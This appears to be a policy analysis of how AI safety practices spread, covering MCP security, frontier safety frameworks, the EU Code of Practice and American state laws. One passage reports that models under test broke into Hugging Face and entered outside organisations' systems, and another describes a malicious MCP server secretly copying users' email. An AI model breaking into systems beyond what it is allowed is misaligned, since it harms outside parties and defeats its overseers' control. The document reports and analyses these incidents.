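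Control over chip supply could still be a powerful way to spread a testing norm. Few developers can train a leading model without thousands of advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A licence could in principle require the customer to run specified tests and let inspectors see the results. The government would have to accept some lost sales and be able to catch cheating. Its power would shrink as chips outside its control improved. DeepSeek's models can already run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Lu and Winter-Levy considered good enough for many everyday uses, though training a leading model is more demanding.

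So far, the United States has moved away from worldwide conditions of this kind. The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but the government never enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Strict conditions on every buyer would make that harder.

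### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a test case for whether security practices can spread along with a technical interface. Anthropic published the open specification in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to connect to other software. A company can write one connector, called a server, for its calendar or customer database, and any application that supports MCP can then use it. People have more reason to write servers as more applications support MCP, and those servers in turn make the protocol more useful to applications.

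MCP spread quickly, as network effects would predict. OpenAI adopted the protocol from its rival Anthropic in March 2025, and Google, Alibaba and Baidu announced support the following month. When Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation that December, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers. No government required companies to adopt the protocol, and it spread among both American and Chinese suppliers without an export programme.

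Its security practices lagged behind. The first version had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was connecting to it. A revision in March 2025 added an optional one based on OAuth, a common method for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The specification also told developers to get a user's consent before an AI system used a tool, but noted that the protocol could not enforce this.

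In October 2025, the security company Astrix published a study of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88 percent required a credential, such as a password or key, but only 8.5 percent used OAuth. More than half relied on fixed keys, which are more dangerous if they leak because they remain valid until someone changes them. That summer, another company, Knostic, had found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them revealed their list of tools without authentication.

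Both companies sell security products, and their samples may overstate the danger. Many open-source servers are experiments, and one that runs only on its owner's laptop may not need OAuth. Even so, developers were adopting the interface much faster than its recommended protections. A server had to follow the message format to work, but it did not need good security.

Better login checks would not have stopped every attack. In September 2025, researchers found that an unofficial server for sending email through the Postmark service had begun secretly copying users' messages to its author. Its earlier versions had worked normally, and users had given it permission to send their email.

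Like 5G, MCP leaves important protections optional. The companies that make the leading AI applications could do for MCP what Google did for website certificates, by refusing to connect to internet servers that lack a proper login. But this login would not show whether the server's author was honest.

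## How safety frameworks for the most advanced models spread

Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol to connect their software to other programs. A frontier safety framework offers no such benefit, yet twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve published their first version before any law required it. The EU and three American states have since created legal duties based on these documents, so we can follow one burdensome safety norm from its first drafts into law.

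### The first company policies

METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic's framework is a set of promises to strengthen protections when a model reaches a given threshold. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model that reaches it needs tighter security against theft and stronger barriers to misuse.

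Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested what to put in them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's main rivals had adopted the practice within eight months of Anthropic, though no law required it, as the market-based explanation predicts. But there is little sign that customers asked for it. The companies probably cared more about their reputations and the regulation they expected.

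### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds and explain what they would do when a model approached one. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. The leading companies' policies already had this structure. The governments added a deadline and recruited companies that had no policy yet.

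Four more companies joined later, making twenty. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published a framework or a draft in February 2025. Eight of the twenty still had no published policy in December 2025. The eight were all three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five from other countries (IBM, Samsung, France's Mistral, the American start-up Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute).

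The South Korean company Naver resembles the imagined Seoul developer from the opening section. It published its framework in June 2024, about a year and a half before Korea's AI law took effect, so the law can't have required it. METR lists nine elements common among the twelve policies and finds five of them in Naver's. The missing elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

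The number of published policies has probably changed little among the best-known developers since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had not. By then, Z.ai and Mistral were 16 months past the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, and neither had faced a penalty for missing it.

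### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out how providers of models with systemic risk should fulfil their duties under the AI Act, which itself gives few details. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drew up the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

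A company that follows the safety chapter has to write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must sort risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model before building one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already used thresholds of this kind.

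The Code also goes beyond most company policies. It adds large-scale manipulation to the usual list of risks (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control). It requires outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified experts. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health.

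Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the Code's first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but only 21 on its September list. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. None of the large developers had left, so the fall is weak evidence about the Code's reach.

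| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, and the major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai |

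Of the twelve companies with published frameworks, six signed the whole Code and xAI signed part of it. Meta, Naver, G42, NVIDIA and the American start-up Magic did not sign. Meta said the Code restricted innovation. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the drafters of "overreach" in the two chapters it did not sign, and that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, including those that refuse to sign the Code. The European Commission says providers that don't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta therefore has the same legal duties in Europe as Google, but has to find its own way to show that it fulfils them. The Act exempts some open-weight models from part of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

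### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its power to enforce these duties took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies or say whether all of them had signed the Code.

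The hardest case so far began with incidents during testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into the model library Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered three outside organisations' systems. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

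By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were preparing cases against both companies that could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission could still argue that the companies had poorly assessed the risks of their own research.

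The answer matters for the framework norm because developers do most of their dangerous-capability testing before release. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, the Commission can't punish a company for testing recklessly, though it could still act if the company released a model without adequately evaluating it. Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies tell the Commission. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders requesting staff and tools to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

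### California, New York and Illinois

American states reached a similar law by a different path. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a model policy that Anthropic proposed to legislators. The earliest of the bills, California's S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on data centres and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition.

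A year after vetoing a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a milder one. S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. This requirement covers companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The computing threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked.

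Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment, but under California's S.B. 53 it risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. However, the state doesn't set the thresholds, so the duty is only as strict as the company's own wording. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer. For example, if one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of biological knowledge, and another promises to "consider" a delay where appropriate, only the first clearly breaks its promise by releasing a model that scores 65 percent.

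An early dispute showed how much the wording matters. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken S.B. 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only when a model also had a certain level of autonomy.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed S.B. 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. The final version moved closer to California's law and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Legislators dropped their earlier requirements for outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. CSIS suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", since other bills moved quickly towards it after it passed. Legislators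 could point to a text that a governor had already signed and companies had already accepted, although the safety practice itself has no network effect here.

In 2026, Illinois approved S.B. 315, which requires outside evaluation and places duties on the evaluators. California and New York had abandoned the outside evaluation requirement. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would apply the states' basic approach nationally while blocking state laws on AI development for three years.

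| Step | What its drafters took from earlier texts | What they added | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from September 2023 | METR's proposal | Each company's own thresholds and tests | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The outline of the company policies | A deadline and more companies | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Manipulation risks, outside evaluators, supervision by the AI Office | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are law |
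| California, September 2025 | A published framework, and the 2023 federal computing threshold | A duty to comply with one's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, December 2025 | California's scope and approach | Incident reports within 72 hours | Binding once in force |
| Illinois, 2026 | The same approach | Compulsory outside evaluation | Binding once in force |

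The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Its testing body, CAISI, has arrangements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early access. Companies can decline to take part, but these agreements can produce evidence that a company's own framework can't, because someone outside the company runs the tests.

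### The same headings, different promises

The nine texts are most alike in procedure. CSIS finds that all of them include a safety framework, some publication of it, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. They differ on which models and harms the procedure covers. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations used in training and extend to threats to fundamental rights. The recent American bills focus on disasters, which S.B. 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

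The EU's computing threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of the one California and New York share, so it covers many more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10²⁶ operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU's strictest duties would cover about 18 models, and the two states' threshold would cover three. The true numbers are probably higher, because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used for their newest models.

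The company policies have a similar gap between form and substance. METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' policies and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82 percent. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability and a process for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities.

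*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, gives the same twelve policies much lower marks. The researchers scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The norm therefore looks far more widespread if we count which elements are present than if we assess how specific and demanding each promise is.

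The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54 percent, which they called the "peer ceiling". If one company scored 40 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10 and 60, the ceiling would be 50, while the companies' own averages would be 20 and 35. A large gap between the ceiling and the median score means that companies have not copied one another's strongest clauses.

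| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes decisions and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, which requires the least new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. By contrast, even the leaders scored below 25 percent on setting an explicit limit for acceptable risk, which suggests that they had not yet worked out how to do it.

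The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement and on a demanding standard taken from industries with decades of experience. They also measure written commitments, so a careful company with a brief policy would score badly. They are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a score of 34 percent is safe enough.

### What changed after the laws

If the EU exported its version of the norm, we should expect companies to add risks that only European rules cover. Manipulation is a good test because the Code covers it and the American state laws do not. In December 2025, five months after the Code's publication, only two of the twelve policies listed manipulation as a threat, NVIDIA's and Google DeepMind's. NVIDIA had not signed the Code. Google had signed, and Google DeepMind added the risk in a new version of its policy in September 2025. The Code may have prompted that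 change, although the company had been studying manipulation for some time.

Other companies may have covered manipulation in unpublished documents they sent to the AI Office. A developer can keep several frameworks as long as their requirements don't conflict. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separate documents take little work to produce, so they can vary between jurisdictions even when the tests are the same everywhere.

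The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, which fits the government-based explanation. But it also found that all of them except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in the third version of its policy. Some of the companies now decide whether to pause based partly on what competitors do.

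That condition makes commercial sense but weakens the norm. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival does, a single careless release could give all three a reason to do so. A strong model from a company with no framework could have the same effect. SaferAI researchers had already warned in their paper that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry.

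We can't say how much the laws contributed to the weaker promises. A company that faces fines for breaking its framework has a reason to remove strict clauses. But competition had also increased, and OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025, before S.B. 53 passed.

### What companies do in practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies on what they have disclosed about their conduct, which adds to the evidence from their published policies. Its Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts received the evidence and graded the areas they knew best from A to F. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across the six.

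| Company | Seoul commitments | Published framework, June 2026 | EU Code | Grade for risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Whole | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Whole | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Whole | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | F | 0.87 |
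| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter | D− | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Whole | F | 0.33 |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant because it covers tests that companies have carried out on their main models. The four companies without a published framework all failed, while those with one received grades from C+ to D−. Having a framework is therefore associated with more testing, though a company more willing to publish would be more likely to have a published framework and get a better grade even if it tested no more than its rivals.

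Mistral's last place in the index counts against the idea that EU law spreads good practice, because Mistral is the leading European developer and signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole Code. Meta refused to sign the Code and came fourth, so signing is evidently a poor guide to a developer's ranking. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so the index can't show the effect of enforcement. Mistral may also have given the AI Office unpublished documents.

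The exact order near the bottom is less meaningful. DeepSeek scored 0.14 points higher than Mistral. If, hypothetically, five reviewers graded each area, changing one reviewer's grade in one area from F to D would raise a company's overall score by about 0.03, so four or five such changes would close the gap. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers had less evidence about them. Answering the survey was itself an indicator, as was endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Companies could therefore score higher by cooperating with the institute that runs the index, but both indicators fall within one of the six areas, so they can't explain the gap between Mistral and Anthropic.

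Even the leaders' testing had serious gaps. No company had tested the models under review with human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. The reviewers found almost no independent checks of companies' own evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after it had been in broad use inside the company.

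The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, shows another gap. It covers public information on 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Developers of 25 of the agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no documented testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Many run on models that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had tested under their own frameworks, but giving a model access to a browser and a bank account creates risks that a test of the model alone may miss. This index also records only what companies disclose.

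The clearest sign that a safety framework can affect a release came in April 2026, when Anthropic, which wrote the first such framework, gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have compelled it. A company with other priorities might have decided differently. The case shows that Anthropic's framework can lead it to give up a wider release, but it is weaker evidence about whether frameworks have changed decisions at other companies.

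### What China's own rules explain

Chinese developers have less need to publish a framework because their government already requires a different kind of test. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers most kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks to check, including discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and content that threatens state power. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

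This is a binding test before release, which American federal law still does not require. The test also leaves little public record, so an index that relies on disclosures may understate how much Chinese companies test. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The institute concluded that the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were due more to those rules than to the companies' own initiative.

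But the Chinese tests mainly cover a model's outputs rather than what a malicious user could do with it. The 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to malicious software and to biological and chemical weapons, but sets no tests for them. The measures also exclude services that the Chinese public can't use, so they do little to protect someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a frontier safety framework that follows the Western pattern, with warning levels and red lines for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The idea has reached Chinese researchers, but China's large commercial developers have made only general pledges, such as those seventeen companies made in December 2024, which include red-teaming.

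### Did regulators export the companies' own norm?

METR and Anthropic had the basic design in 2023 and every later text kept it, so regulators did not invent the norm. The legislators who succeeded stayed close to what leading companies already did. S.B. 1047 went well beyond company practice and failed. Anthropic published its model policy while legislators were still working on S.B. 53 and endorsed the bill before it passed, which resembles the lobbying route Vogel described for car exhaust standards.

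CSIS doubts that this was a Brussels Effect and calls the process "coevolution." It notes that the same people worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then led work on the Code's safety measures, and the researcher Rishi Bommasani helped with both the Code and a report that Newsom commissioned for California. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. CSIS has a reason to play down the EU's part, because it wants to persuade an American administration that dislikes European regulation to accept these laws. But its chronology supports its view, since the federal computing threshold came before the EU's final text and the state laws use the American figure.

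Regulators still did what the market had not by making companies answerable for promises they could previously drop, and the EU extended that duty to companies that had refused to sign anything. Regulators had less success when they tried to add to the norm. Outside evaluation remained a requirement with exceptions in the EU and a firm rule in Illinois, but California and New York dropped it from their bills. Few companies have publicly added the risk of manipulation to their frameworks.

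The market-based explanation accounts for the first imitators but not the later ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba won users around the world without a framework, and the leading companies loosened their promises to pause when competition increased. The opening section's table lists both facts as evidence against this explanation. Formal standards committees had almost no part in this history. Experts negotiated the Code among interested parties, much as a committee would, but the Commission convened them and the AI Act gave companies their main reason to sign.
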